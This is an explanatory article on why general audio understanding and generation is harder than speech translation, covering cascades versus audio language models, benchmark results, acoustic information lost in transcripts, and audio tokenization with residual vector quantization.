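# Why general audio understanding and generation is harder than speech translation: non-speech sounds, music and conversation

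## How a speech translation system works and what it assumes

Speech translation automatically converts speech in one language into text or speech in another. General audio understanding and generation is a wider task. The system has to handle whatever a microphone picks up, such as alarms, traffic, music, singing or several people talking at once, and may have to produce such sounds as well. Both tasks start from the same kind of recording and often use the same neural networks. But much of the difficulty of the wider task comes from design decisions that work well only for translating speech, so it is not just speech translation with more training data.

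### From air pressure to numbers

A digital recording is a list of air pressure measurements taken by a microphone at even intervals, and the sampling rate is the number of measurements per second. Most speech systems use a rate of 16,000 (16 kHz). A recording can hold frequencies only up to half its sampling rate, so these systems are limited to 8,000 hertz (cycles per second), which is enough to tell words apart. Music producers use 44,100 measurements per second or more, because cymbals and breath noise contain frequencies well above 8,000 hertz.

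A single number in that list means little on its own, so most systems first compute a spectrogram. Software cuts the recording into overlapping slices of about 25 milliseconds, with a new slice starting every 10 milliseconds, and measures each slice's energy in several dozen frequency bands. The result is a picture in which time runs from left to right, frequency runs from bottom to top, and brightness shows energy. A vowel appears as a stack of horizontal stripes, an "s" as a smear near the top, and an electronic beep as a thin line or two.

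An encoder is the part of a model that turns this picture (or, in some models, the raw samples) into a sequence of vectors, which are lists of numbers that the rest of the model works on. A language model is a network that generates text by repeatedly predicting the next word or piece of a word from the text so far. Nearly every system below combines an encoder with a language model.

### One sentence through a cascade

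The traditional speech translation system is a cascade, a chain of separate models. *Timbre-Aware LLM-based Direct Speech-to-Speech Translation Extendable to Multiple Language Pairs* (2026) traces the design from the early JANUS system through a Japanese research system for travel conversations to products from Google and Huawei.

Speech recognition (ASR) comes first. An encoder processes the spectrogram and a decoder writes the Spanish text. The usual measure of its mistakes is the word error rate,

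WER = (S + D + I) / N,

where S, D and I are the numbers of words that the system substituted, deleted and inserted, and N is the number of words in a correct transcript. *AlignAtt4LLM* (2026), which describes a recent cascade, reports 7.4% on 21 complete scientific talks, or about one word in fourteen.

Machine translation then turns the Spanish text into "Did you turn off the oven?" This stage has no access to the sound. If the recogniser misses the first vowel and writes "¿Pagaste el horno?", the translator will produce "Did you pay for the oven?", because the Spanish text is grammatical and shows no sign of the mistake. Researchers call this error propagation.

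Speech synthesis (TTS) reads the English sentence aloud. Some synthesisers can copy a voice from a short sample, so the English may sound like the woman.

In Spanish, the question "did you turn off the oven?" can have the same words and word order as the statement "you turned off the oven", with intonation marking the difference. The recogniser has to detect that intonation to print the question marks, but the transcript keeps nothing else of it, so it doesn't record whether the speaker sounded worried, bored or furious.

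The cascade's main strength is that each part can learn from its own data. Recordings with transcripts are plentiful, and text with translations is even more so. An engineer can also replace one part without changing the others.

### Direct models, and language models that take in speech

A direct model translates speech without first transcribing it in the source language. The best-known example is SeamlessM4T, which Meta released in 2023 and which accepts speech in about a hundred languages. A speech encoder feeds a decoder that writes the translation as text. For spoken output, another component predicts sound units from the decoder's output, and a final one turns those units into a waveform. The model therefore doesn't transcribe the woman's Spanish, but it still writes her words in English before it produces English speech.

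The rules in *Offline ST track* (2026), for the oldest contest at the annual International Conference on Spoken Language Translation (IWSLT), define "end-to-end" more strictly. An end-to-end system may not use a discrete intermediate representation, such as a transcript, and every part it uses for decoding must have been trained on the whole task.

More recent systems, called audio language models or, in much of the translation literature, "SpeechLLMs", connect speech to a general language model. Luu and Bojar (2025), in *End-to-end Automatic Speech Recognition and Speech Translation*, built a small one. They used the encoder of Whisper, OpenAI's speech recogniser, unchanged. Because the encoder produces far more vectors than a sentence has words, a convolution layer condenses every five into one. A projection layer then resizes each vector to match the language model's word vectors. The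 language model (Google's Gemma 2, with 9 billion parameters, worked best) receives these vectors as its prompt and writes both the transcript and the German translation. They trained the system on about 400 hours of English TED talks with transcripts and translations.

Which system ranks first depends on the metric. BLEU, an older score, counts word sequences that a translation shares with a human reference, while COMET is a neural network trained to imitate human ratings. On a test set from the IWSLT contest of 2022, a cascade of Whisper and the translation model NLLB got 41.9 BLEU, against 39.6 for the new model and 34.1 for SeamlessM4T. The new model had the highest COMET score, with 70.3 against 65.3 for the cascade and 60.3 for SeamlessM4T, even though its own transcripts had nearly twice Whisper's word error rate (22.6% against 11.8%). This is at least compatible with the main argument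 for direct models, that not every recognition error has to carry over into the translation.

### Which design translates best

The broadest comparison so far is the Hearing to Translate suite, from December 2025. Papi, Garcia Gilabert and colleagues (2025), in *The Effectiveness of Speech Modality Integration into LLMs*, set 6 audio language models against 4 direct models and 12 cascades, on 16 benchmarks, 13 language pairs and 9 conditions such as noise, accents and long recordings. All 22 were open models with fewer than 32 billion parameters. Most of the scores come from a version of COMET that needs no human reference, with the maximum penalty for output in the wrong language. Higher is better. Some of the main ones:

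| System | Read sentences, from English | Read sentences, into English | European Parliament, from English | YouTube clips, from English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SeamlessM4T (direct) | 88.6 | 88.3 | 77.1 | 26.6 |
| Whisper + Aya (cascade) | 93.2 | 92.6 | 91.4 | 66.2 |
| Qwen3-Omni (audio language model) | 94.4 | 93.5 | 91.8 | 66.3 |

Papi and colleagues conclude that cascades remain the most reliable choice overall. This is consistent with the bottom row because scores vary less among cascades than among audio language models. On read sentences from English, all twelve cascades scored between 91.7 and 93.6, while the audio language models ranged from 71.0 to above 94. A cascade picked at random therefore does well, though the best audio language model does slightly better. Qwen3-Omni also won most comparisons with cascades that Papi and colleagues built around Qwen3, the language model family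 it uses, though usually by a point or two.

The YouTube column is more informative because its clips contain background noise and run for 30 to 50 seconds. When the language model Aya was given SeamlessM4T's transcripts, the score rose only to 36.6, but with Whisper's transcripts it reached 66.2, so most of the problem was speech recognition.

Native speakers rated 60 items for each of eight language pairs and gave similar scores to a cascade (81.7), an audio language model (80.4) and SeamlessM4T (78.3). With gaps and samples this small, the scores are only weak evidence that the cascade is better than the audio language model.

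Evaluations from 2026 complicate the ranking but don't overturn it. *MLLP-VRAIN UPV system for the IWSLT 2026 Simultaneous Speech Translation task* (2026) describes a cascade, chosen because cascades had done best at IWSLT the year before. *Benchmarking Speech-to-Speech Translation Models* (Koudounas, Futami and colleagues, 2026) evaluated spoken output across 1,248 combinations of model and language. Architectures differed by only a few points on translation quality, but by more than 30% on naturalness and on keeping the speaker's voice. Listeners preferred the three-stage cascade for 70% of medical clips, and SeamlessM4T got no first-place votes in any domain.

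*NaijaS2ST* (2026), a benchmark for Nigerian languages, is a clear exception. On it, a fine-tuned SeamlessM4T and Google's Gemini 3.1 both beat the cascade for translation into text. *NaijaS2ST* attributes this to recognition errors compounding in the translation step. The case for cascades depends on good recognisers, which most of the world's languages do not have.

A model that doesn't produce a visible transcript may still use only the words in the audio. *The Cascade Equivalence Hypothesis* (2026) compared audio language models with cascades built on the same language model. One audio model, Ultravox, behaved almost exactly like its matching cascade, as if it made a transcript internally and worked from it.

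### Where translation is still hard

Papi and colleagues measured most difficulties as a relative loss,

Δ = 100 · (Q_A − Q_B) / Q_A,

where Q_A is the score under easy conditions and Q_B the score under hard ones.

Noise does the most damage, and how much depends heavily on the kind of noise. When translating from English, Whisper + Aya lost about 8% of its score with ambient noise mixed in and 51% with babble, the murmur of other voices. Every system lost at least 38% with babble. In noise, the cascades' recognisers often invented text, and the language model, which had no access to the audio, repeated or embellished it. Nearly all the audio language models held up as well or better. *The Cascade Equivalence Hypothesis* reports the opposite, with cascades ahead in background noise. The two studies tested different models, which may explain the disagreement, so it is not yet safe to say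 that either design copes better with noise.

Hesitations and repetitions reduced the performance of Whisper + Aya by about 6% and SeamlessM4T by about 45%, though the test inserts them automatically into audiobook recordings, and real hesitation is messier. Moving from standard Mandarin to regional varieties also reduced performance, by 39% for Whisper + Aya and 18% for the audio language model Voxtral.

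The systems differ most on long recordings. Two audio language models, DeSTA2 and Qwen2-Audio, lost over 90% of their score on whole talks, while several cascades lost almost nothing. Xie, Gaido and colleagues (2026), in *FBK's Long-form SpeechLLMs for IWSLT 2026 Instruction Following*, still found long output unstable and got their most robust results by cutting the audio every 30 seconds.

### What the pipeline takes for granted

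All these systems, and the tests used to rank them, share a set of reasonable assumptions. Each assumption makes translation easier but does not hold for some kinds of general audio.

1. The words carry the message. IWSLT's scoring ignores tags for applause and laughter. Papi and colleagues found cascades steadier than most other systems on emotional speech, but their scorer rates the translated text, so a system that drops the emotion entirely loses nothing by it. When researchers do test for more than words, the gap shows. Ward, de Korte and colleagues (2026), in *The Interspeech 2026 Challenge on Transfer of Pragmatic Intent in Speech-to-Speech Translation*, asked whether what a speaker is trying to do with an utterance survives translation, and the best system fell 1.2 points short of human performance on a 5-point scale.

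2. One voice matters and the rest is noise. IWSLT lists overlapping speakers and background noise among the recording conditions that make its test data varied and hard. Koudounas and colleagues point out that their measure of voice similarity can penalise a system that "correctly" removes noise from its input. For translation, removing it is indeed correct. For a system that has to report what is going on in a room, the same step destroys evidence.

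3. The input arrives in finished utterances. Post and Hoang (2025), in *Effects of automatic alignment on speech translation metrics*, note that much research uses audio that people have already cut into segments, which no product can count on. Koudounas and colleagues likewise test only complete utterances and leave delay out. Live conversation adds the further problem of deciding when someone has finished.

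4. Paired training data exist. Somebody has recorded speech and somebody has written down what it says or means. Even here the supply is uneven: for the most restricted category of its 2026 contest, IWSLT lists eleven collections of text paired with translations and only two of speech paired with translations. A cascade gets round the shortage by learning recognition and translation separately. That trick needs a transcript in the middle, and a slamming door does not have one.

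5. Somebody can score the output against a reference. IWSLT ranks its entries by COMET against human translations. Papi and colleagues had to manage without references on most benchmarks, and where references existed, scoring with and without them ranked systems almost identically. Agreement with people was weaker: a correlation of about 0.5 over all ratings, and only about 0.15 when the task was to order several translations of the same sentence. For the sound of the output it was worse still. Koudounas and colleagues found that two standard automatic measures of natural-sounding speech had no correlation, or a negative one, with what listeners preferred.

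### Twenty seconds in a kitchen

An invented 20-second recording tests the first three assumptions at once. A radio plays a song throughout, and a smoke alarm starts to beep. A woman asks, "¿Apagaste el horno?", and a child talks over her. When it works well, a Spanish-to-English cascade returns one sentence in a calm synthetic voice: "Did you turn off the oven?"

| In the recording | What happens to it in the cascade |
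|---|---|
| The woman's words | The recogniser transcribes them, and the other two stages translate and speak them |
| Her tone | A question mark at most |
| The smoke alarm | Nothing; the transcript has no word for it |
| The song | Ignored, or the recogniser mixes some lyrics into her sentence |
| The child | Left out, or run together with the woman's words as if one person had spoken |

The sentence correctly translates what the woman said, and it would score well on every measure described above. On a bad run, though, the recogniser may garble the question or write a sentence that nobody spoke. The child and the radio singer are both voices, so this case is closer to the babble test than to the milder test with ambient noise.

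The alarm is the most obvious loss. Household smoke alarms commonly sound at around 3,000 hertz, well within the range of a 16 kHz recording, and the beeps would appear in the spectrogram as bright, regular dashes. They are lost when the recogniser writes text. Someone who gets only the English sentence would take it for a routine question about an oven, while someone who also heard the alarm would go and look. The acoustic surplus is the information about the right answer that is in the audio but missing from its transcript. Its size depends on what the listener wants to know. It is close to zero for a listener who wants to know what the woman asked, but includes nearly all the useful information for one who wants to know whether anything is wrong in the room.

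## Deciding whether a transcript is enough

One way to test whether a transcript is enough for a task is to have one person answer a question from the recording and another answer it from an accurate transcript. If the reader does as well as the listener, a cascade loses nothing by keeping only the words. If the listener does better, a stronger language model at the end of the cascade won't make up the difference, because the transcript leaves out information the model needs.

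### The surplus in bits

*The Cascade Equivalence Hypothesis* turns this test into a formula. With A for the audio, T for the transcript and Y for the right answer, the acoustic surplus is

ΔI = I(A;Y) − I(T;Y).

I stands for mutual information, the amount by which learning one thing reduces uncertainty about another. The unit is the bit. A fair coin toss holds one bit of uncertainty, and a choice among four equally likely options holds two. In general, the uncertainty about Y is H(Y) = −Σ p(y) log₂ p(y), and

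I(X;Y) = H(Y) − H(Y|X),

which is the uncertainty before seeing X minus the average uncertainty that remains afterwards.

Suppose someone wants to know the topic of the woman's question in the kitchen recording, and that cooking, money, travel and health are equally likely. The uncertainty is 2 bits. The transcript, "¿Apagaste el horno?", shows that the topic is cooking, so it supplies both bits. The audio supplies the same 2 bits, so its surplus over the transcript is 0.

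Now suppose the question is whether a smoke alarm is sounding, and the odds are even. The uncertainty is 1 bit, and the audio removes all of it. If people say the same things with or without an alarm, a words-only transcript provides 0 bits, so the audio's surplus over the transcript is the full 1 bit.

That condition may not hold, since people do ask about ovens when alarms go off. Suppose the question turns up in 80% of recordings with an alarm and 20% of those without. A reader who sees it can then put the chance of an alarm at 80%. The transcript supplies about 0.28 bits, and the surplus falls to 0.72 bits.

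Bits measure how uncertain an answer is, regardless of how much it matters. If an alarm sounds in only one kitchen recording in a hundred, the uncertainty about whether a given recording contains an alarm is about 0.08 bits. The surplus for that question can't be larger than this, even if the alarm signals a serious fire.

In *What Do Prosody and Text Convey?*, Yadavalli, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) estimated the surplus for real speech. They trained some classifiers on transcripts (using the language model GPT-2) and others on audio (using speech encoders such as Whisper's), then measured how much uncertainty each left. Because the audio determines the words, subtracting the uncertainty left by audio from that left by transcripts gives the surplus. For single English sentences from sitcoms and podcasts, the surplus was 0.20 bits for sarcasm, 0.46 for emotion and 0.38 for whether the sentence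 was a question. Audio carried over ten times as much information as text about sarcasm and emotion, but only 2.4 times as much about questions, which English word order often reveals.

These figures probably overstate what a modern cascade would lose. GPT-2 is an old, small model, and it was given single sentences without the surrounding conversation, which often reveals sarcasm. Yadavalli and colleagues also deleted the question marks, which a recogniser would print. But even the best audio classifiers removed only about a fifth of the uncertainty about sarcasm and emotion, so the recordings may contain more information than anyone has yet extracted.

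The main jobs fall roughly into this order:

| Job | What a plain transcript keeps | Acoustic surplus |
|---|---|---|
| Translation into text, factual questions about what someone said | Nearly everything | Close to zero |
| Emotion | Words that name or imply a feeling | Small to large, depending on the material |
| Sarcasm | Statements too absurd to be sincere | Large without context |
| Timing, such as pauses and interruptions | The order of the words, sometimes their times | Large |
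| Speaker identity | Names and turns of phrase | Nearly everything |
| Sound events | Whatever people happen to mention | Nearly everything |
| Music | Lyrics, if the recogniser catches them | Nearly everything else |

### Audio models that behave like cascades

A large surplus means that the audio could help, but a given model may not use it. *The Cascade Equivalence Hypothesis*, from February 2026, predicts that where the surplus is near zero, an audio language model and a cascade built on the same language model will give the same answers, including the same wrong ones.

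The study's main methodological contribution is comparing each audio model with a cascade that uses the same language model. It paired Whisper with Llama 3.1 to match Ultravox, with Qwen2 to match Qwen2-Audio, and with Phi-4-mini to match Phi-4-Multimodal. Without this matching, a difference between two language models could be mistaken for a difference between hearing and reading. A fourth audio model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, had no matching cascade because Google doesn't release its language model separately. *Incongruence-Aware Evaluation of Multimodal Speech Emotion Recognition in Audio Large Language Models* (2026) similarly warns that when one model reads the transcript and another gets the audio, the apparent effect of a clash between words and tone can reverse.

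Four of the six tasks used synthetic speech: answering trivia questions, sorting news items into four topics, rating statements as positive or negative, and answering commonsense questions. The words should be enough for all four. The other two tasks used real television dialogue: naming the emotion in lines from *Friends* (the MELD dataset) and detecting sarcasm in sitcoms (MUStARD).

The study measured agreement with Cohen's kappa,

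κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e),

where p_o is the share of items on which two systems agree and p_e is the share expected by chance. On news topics, Ultravox and its matching cascade reached 0.93, where 1 is perfect agreement. When both were wrong, they chose the same wrong topic 96% of the time, against 33% by chance. In 81% of those shared errors the transcription was correct, so the fault lay with the language model they had in common. Matching mattered too: on commonsense questions, Ultravox's agreement was 0.65 with a cascade built on another language model and 0.78 with its own.

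Qwen2-Audio behaved less like a cascade, with agreement between 0.54 and 0.85 on the tasks where the words are enough. So the claim that "audio models are secretly cascades" is fair for Ultravox but exaggerated for the group as a whole.

The study also looked for a transcript inside the models using the logit lens, a technique that converts the vectors at each layer into words from the model's output vocabulary. In Ultravox, almost nothing readable appeared in the first half of the network, but by the last layer about a third of the resulting words matched the real transcript. When a separate copy of Llama worked only from this broken text, its agreement with Ultravox was 0.94 on news topics but 0.14 on positive and negative statements. A few surviving words like "football" are enough to identify a topic, but a missing "not" reverses the sentiment of a statement.

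The study then erased the directions in the models' internal vectors that best predicted the text, and accuracy fell to almost zero on all five classification tasks. Erasing the same number of random directions lowered Ultravox's accuracy on news topics by only 4 points. This suggests that the models need text-like information to answer. But near-zero accuracy on a yes-or-no task is far below what guessing would achieve. The erasure was also active while the models wrote their answers, so it may have left them unable to reply at all.

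### Access to the audio is not use of it

On the two television tasks the audio models should have pulled ahead. Mostly they didn't:

| System | Emotion (MELD), % correct | Sarcasm (MUStARD), % correct |
|---|---|---|
| Whisper + Qwen2.5 (cascade) | 51.8 | 60.0 |
| Ultravox | 39.8 | 57.7 |
| Qwen2-Audio | 43.6 | 52.8 |
| Phi-4-Multimodal | 30.2 | 61.0 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 51.9 | 68.1 |

Access to the audio clearly helps only Gemini, and only on sarcasm. The cascade in this table uses a different language model from the others, so some of the gap may come from how well each model interprets text. Still, three models given the actors' voices did worse at naming emotions than a system given only the script.

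All four audio models date from 2024 and early 2025, which is old for this field. The closest thing to a current replication is *Beyond the Transcript* (November 2026), in which Peng, Nuchged and Yao tested 19 open models and Gemini 3.1 Pro on 92 tasks. They asked each question once with the original recording and once with a synthetic voice reading its transcript. The synthetic version keeps the words but replaces the speaker and removes any background sound. The difference in accuracy measures how much the model gains from the original sound.

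| Kind of question | Open models, accuracy | Gain from the recording | Gemini 3.1 Pro, accuracy | Gain from the recording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The words | 76.9% | about 0 | 90.2% | about 0 |
| The recording as a whole (speaker, emotion, scene) | 46.7% | 9.8 points | 75.3% | 27.7 points |
| Patterns within it (stress, pauses, pitch) | 33.5% | 3.1 points | 75.4% | 26.4 points |

A second measure, the gain from adding the recording to a written transcript, gave much the same results. The first row, which covers newer models, supports the equivalence result. The other two rows show that an audio model can make real use of sound, although most open models use it little.

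The open models often go wrong after they have encoded the sound. Peng and colleagues trained simple classifiers on the vectors inside Google's open model Gemma-4 12B. A classifier using the fourth layer could tell which of two speech segments was higher in pitch 97.9% of the time. The model itself answered correctly 49.4% of the time, about the same as guessing. *Where Does the Sound Go?* (2026) likewise found usable acoustic information in a model's final layer that the last step failed to turn into the right answer. Because such classifiers are trained on the exact task, some of the gap may come from that training rather than from information the model fails to use.

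Peng and Nuchged (2026), in *Represented but Ignored*, compared models' answers when given the transcript, the audio, or the transcript with a written description of the speaker's tone. In 7 of 11 combinations of model and task, the tone could be read from the model's internal representations, yet the model answered worse with the audio than with the transcript and description. *When Audio-LLMs Don't Listen* (2026) found that four leading models tended to follow text that contradicted the speech, even when told to trust the speech.

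Training can fix some of this. Peng and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Omni-7B on 219 hours of audio with questions about the audio's acoustic properties. Its accuracy on patterns within a recording rose from 34.0% to 78.4%, slightly above Gemini's, and its accuracy on words barely changed. But most of the test questions had the same formats as the training questions. On seven conversational emotion and sarcasm tasks whose formats didn't match the training questions, Qwen gained 4.3 points and Gemma-4, after similar training, lost 4.1.

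### When direct audio makes things worse

In principle the surplus can't be negative, because the recogniser computes the transcript from the audio, but in practice a model can do worse with the audio than with the transcript. *Do Multi-Turn Conversational Capabilities Carry Over from Text to Speech?* (2026) tested recent models on the same 354 conversations in ten languages, both as accurate transcripts and as speech. A reply succeeded only if it met every requirement, such as remembering an earlier instruction.

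| Model | From transcripts | From speech |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8 Omni | 60.9% | 60.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 63.0% | 54.4% |
| Muse Spark 1.2 | 64.0% | 32.4% |

Of the six models tested, Muse Spark did best with text and worst with speech. Replacing the earlier spoken turns with its own transcripts recovered some of the loss, so at least part of the problem was using earlier audio rather than recognising the words. Some of the researchers work at Alibaba, which makes Qwen, and most of the speech was synthetic, but it is hard to attribute a 31.6-point drop to either.

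Results conflict on whether noise favors working from a transcript or from the audio. In *The Cascade Equivalence Hypothesis*, Gemini 2.0 Flash beat the Whisper + Qwen2.5 cascade by 2.0 points at rating statements in clean audio, but trailed it by 5.6 points when background babble was as loud as the speaker. Choi, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness of Text-Only Adapted Speech LLMs for Spoken Semantic Parsing*, found the opposite in noise for voice commands. At the same noise level, a fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Omni-7B got 65.8% of one set of smart-home commands completely right, compared with 60.2% for Whisper with a Qwen2.5 model of the same size. On a company's own commands, the scores were 55.3% and 44.8%.

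Both studies used the same version of Whisper and took babble from the same collection, so the recogniser doesn't explain the disagreement. The case for the cascade is stronger when exact words matter. In one of Choi and colleagues' examples, the smaller audio model turned a request for rap music into one for rock, while the cascade got it right.

### A cascade on a general audio leaderboard

*AHELM* (2025), a benchmark led by Stanford researchers, compared 14 audio language models with three plain cascades in ten areas, including perception, reasoning, emotion, robustness and safety. Each cascade passed a transcript to the language model GPT-4o. The best cascade ranked sixth of the 17 systems and beat 9 of the 14 audio models. Gemini 2.5 Pro came first.

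That is a strong result for a system with access only to words, but it depends on what the benchmark measures. Six of the ten areas (bias, fairness, multilinguality, robustness, toxicity and safety) consist of speech, and several of those tests score transcription itself. The cascades placed second, third and fifth in robustness to noise. Some open audio models also lost points for adding text around a correct transcript, such as the opening "The speech is in English, saying". The cascades did poorly at identifying music, as expected.

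In *AHELM*'s emotion tests, the cascades did best on MELD but landed in the lower half on MUStARD. *AHELM* concludes from an inspection of the data that MELD's emotions are often obvious from the words, while sarcasm depends on delivery and on who is talking to whom. This makes the audio models' poor results on MELD in the Cascade Equivalence study less surprising, because the voice had less to add. How much the voice adds about emotion also depends on the material. Yadavalli and colleagues found almost nothing about emotion in the words of podcast sentences.

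Like the Cascade Equivalence study, *AHELM* tested an earlier generation of models. Its newest models are from May 2025, and Gemini 3.1 Pro's results suggest that the best audio models now get much more information from the sound.

### Writing the sound into the transcript

How much the audio adds beyond a transcript depends on what the transcript contains, and it can contain more than words. A cascade can add tags for sounds, speakers and tone. One of the baselines in *DeSTA2.5-Audio* (2025) combines a speech recogniser with an audio captioner, a model that describes sounds in sentences, and passes both texts to a language model. For tone, *Beyond Text* (2026) measures the volume, pitch and speaking rate of each utterance, and how much each of these varies, then converts the six values into labels from "very low" to "very high".

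Lu, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *How Auditory Knowledge in LLM Backbones Shapes Audio Language Models*, provide the best test of how much this recovers. They gave Gemini 2.5 Pro questions from two benchmarks, MMAU and MMAR, with either a Whisper transcript or a detailed description of the recording. Their results also include its scores with the audio itself. All figures are percentages correct:

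| Input | MMAU, all | Sound | Music | Speech | MMAR, all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper transcript | 61.7 | 52.6 | 53.6 | 79.0 | 61.6 |
| Detailed description | 70.9 | 68.8 | 66.5 | 77.5 | 71.8 |
| Audio | 71.6 | – | – | – | 74.7 |

The description closed 93% of the gap between transcript and audio on MMAU and 78% on MMAR, which has harder reasoning questions. Nearly all the improvement on MMAU came from sound and music. (The plain transcript's scores there are higher than they should be, because the wording of some benchmark questions gives the answer away.)

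But Gemini 2.5 Pro also wrote the descriptions from the audio, so the first stage of a cascade like this still needs a model that can interpret general sound. With descriptions from a weaker captioner, the MMAR score dropped to 65.5.

Current models may even do better with a description than with the sound. *Do Audio LLMs HEAR Pain?* (2026) tested models on comparing pain in two recordings of the same speaker. Describing the acoustic cues in text improved Gemini 3.1 Pro's score by up to 32.2 points, and the descriptions alone mostly worked better than the descriptions with the audio. This is a good practical reason to use tags, but it is stronger evidence of how poorly models use audio than of how much the audio contains.

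For the kitchen recording, a tagged transcript might look like this:

| Seconds | Entry |
|---|---|
| 0–20 | Music: pop song, probably from a radio |
| 6–20 | Alarm: repeated high beeps |
| 9–10 | Woman, volume high, pitch very high, rate high: "¿Apagaste el horno?" |
| 9–11 | Child, overlapping: words unclear |

This is a big improvement on "Did you turn off the oven?" because a language model could now translate the question and add that an alarm is sounding. If the alarm tag is always right, the surplus for the alarm question falls from 1 bit to 0, but it rises quickly with errors. Suppose an alarm is as likely as not, and the tagger is right nine times out of ten whether or not there is one. The tag then passes on only about 0.53 bits, so nearly half of the surplus remains.

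The woman's tone is harder to convey in text. Loud, high and fast speech could mean that she is afraid, angry or raising her voice over a radio. *VoiceGiraffe* (2026), a benchmark of hour-long recordings, similarly found that timed captions worked well for following content and events but badly for tone, subtle differences between sounds and exact timing.

The table also can't be used to answer questions that nobody planned for, such as which song is playing, whether the alarm is in the kitchen or next door, or whether the child sounds frightened or is just singing along. A designer could shrink the surplus for any of these questions by adding a tag, but would have to think of the question before the audio is gone.

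## Choosing how to represent sound inside the model

An audio language model avoids the limits of written tags by working from numbers computed from the recording, but this also loses some information. How much is lost depends on the sampling rate, the recordings the encoder was trained on, and whether the model keeps the encoder's vectors or replaces them with codes from a fixed list.

### What 16 kHz sampling removes

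The 8,000-hertz limit of a 16 kHz recording exists because a recorder needs more than two measurements per cycle to capture a tone. At that rate, a tone of 9,000 hertz gets fewer than two, and its measurements come out identical to those of a 7,000 hertz tone. For measurement number n,

cos(2π · 9,000 · n / 16,000) = cos(2πn − 2π · 7,000 · n / 16,000) = cos(2π · 7,000 · n / 16,000),

because whole turns make no difference to a cosine. To keep high tones from turning up as false low ones, recording software filters out everything above 8,000 hertz before it samples. After that, a network can guess at the missing frequencies but can't recover them.

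That loss matters little for translating speech, but a model for music or birdsong needs a higher rate from the start, which means more data per second of sound.

### Encoders that learned from speech, and encoders that learned from sound

The broadest comparison of encoders is *MAEB*, a February 2026 benchmark in which El Assadi, Chung and colleagues tested 53 models on 30 tasks covering speech, music, environmental sound and animal calls. For the classification tasks, they left each encoder unchanged and trained a simple classifier on its vectors, with only eight examples per class. A high score therefore means that the vectors already make the answer easy to find.

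SeamlessM4T, the translation model described earlier, was the best at recognising what a speaker wanted in 10 of 12 languages, but it was not as strong on music or environmental sound. CLAP, a family of models that learn to match sounds with written captions, did well on environmental sound but scored below 15% in every language on the same speech test, which is close to guessing.

The contrast also appears within speech. On recordings from the European Parliament, one CLAP model identified the speaker's gender 94.4% of the time and the language 30.0% of the time. Whisper-medium, a mid-sized version of OpenAI's recogniser, scored 59.2% on gender and 99.4% on language. A plausible reason is that a recogniser has to produce the same text whoever is talking, so its training favours vectors that carry less information about the voice.

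But the split between speech and sound is not clean. Whisper-medium ranked third of all 53 models, and second on the 19 tasks that use only audio. The ranking is a Borda count, which combines the models' rankings on each task, so it favours consistent results over a few very high scores. It also favours speech models somewhat, since 23 of the 30 tasks involve language. On those 23 alone, Whisper-medium's average drops only from 46.7% to 44.2%, while the average of the Audio Spectrogram Transformer (AST), which was trained on labelled YouTube sounds, drops from 44.2% to 36.8%. AST's average therefore depends much more on the tasks without language, though Whisper is still useful on them.

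In a larger collection of 94 tasks, AST led on music, environmental sound and animal calls, while a model built on a multimodal language model led on speech. A speech encoder is therefore a reasonable starting point for general audio, but not enough on its own.

It is less certain how much the choice of encoder matters once the encoder is connected to a language model. El Assadi and colleagues found that better encoders correlated with better audio language models (R² = 0.86), but they compared only four models, and the correlation was not statistically significant.

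### Vectors or tokens

An encoder outputs continuous vectors, whose numbers can take any value. The alternative is to replace each vector with one or more codec tokens, which are entries from a fixed list. Like transcription, this step can lose information but never add any.

Mousavi, Maimon and colleagues (2025), in *Discrete Audio Tokens*, measured the loss across speech, music and general audio. They trained small models on top of either continuous vectors or tokens and compared the results:

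| Task | Continuous vectors | Best tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Recognising clean English speech (word error rate, lower is better) | 4.1% | 4.8% |
| Recognising emotion in speech | 63.1% | 63.2% |
| Identifying music genre | 87.0% | 70.3% |
| Identifying environmental sounds | 92.9% | 37.0% |

The loss is small or absent for speech but severe for music and everyday sounds. Part of that difference comes from the experimental set-up. The best speech tokens came from WavLM, a strong speech encoder from Microsoft, whereas the sound and music tokens came from codecs built for compression. The sound and genre datasets are also small, and Mousavi and colleagues found that tokens need more training data than vectors do. The 37% figure is therefore a reason to be cautious about using codec tokens for listening, but it doesn't show how much every possible kind of token would lose.

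Models use tokens anyway because they make sound easier to generate. A language model already generates text by picking each token from a fixed vocabulary, and codec tokens let it generate sound the same way. Predicting a continuous vector is harder because there may be several good continuations. If the next note could be a C or an E, a model trained to minimise its average error will predict something between the two instead of either note.

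Tokens are a convenient choice for generating sound, but not the only one. *A Tutorial on Generative Models for Music Audio* (Modrzejewski, Kurkowska and Herremans, 2026) describes two main families of music generator since 2023. One predicts codec tokens, and the other uses diffusion, which starts from random noise and removes it step by step to produce continuous vectors.

### Residual vector quantization, step by step

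A neural codec has three parts. An encoder turns each short slice of audio, called a frame, into a vector. A quantizer replaces the vector with tokens, and a decoder rebuilds the waveform from them. Engineers usually train all three together to make the rebuilt sound match the original, often with a second network that tries to tell the two apart.

The simplest quantizer has one codebook, a numbered list of vectors, and outputs the number of the entry closest to the encoder's vector. A single codebook precise enough for music would be impractically long. Residual vector quantization (RVQ) instead uses several short codebooks in sequence, each encoding the error left by the previous one.

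Call the encoder's vector z and set the first remainder to r₁ = z. At stage m, the quantizer finds the entry in codebook m closest to the remainder and subtracts it:

q_m = the k that minimises ‖r_m − c_k^(m)‖²

r_(m+1) = r_m − c_(q_m)^(m)

Here c_k^(m) is entry k of codebook m, and q_m is the token. The decoder adds up the chosen entries to approximate z.

A small example uses a vector of two numbers, (6.5, 1.2), and three codebooks with four entries each. The first codebook holds the corners of a square at (0, 0), (0, 8), (8, 0) and (8, 8). The second holds the four points (±2, ±2), and the third holds the four points (±0.5, ±0.5).

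| Stage | To encode | Closest entry | Error left | Size of error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (6.5, 1.2) | (8, 0) | (−1.5, 1.2) | 1.92 |
| 2 | (−1.5, 1.2) | (−2, 2) | (0.5, −0.8) | 0.94 |
| 3 | (0.5, −0.8) | (0.5, −0.5) | (0, −0.3) | 0.30 |

The three entries add up to (6.5, 1.5), close to the original. The codebooks hold 12 entries in total but can represent 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 different points. The gain is far larger in real codecs, where four codebooks of 2,048 entries each store 8,192 vectors but can represent 2,048⁴, or about 18 trillion, combinations.

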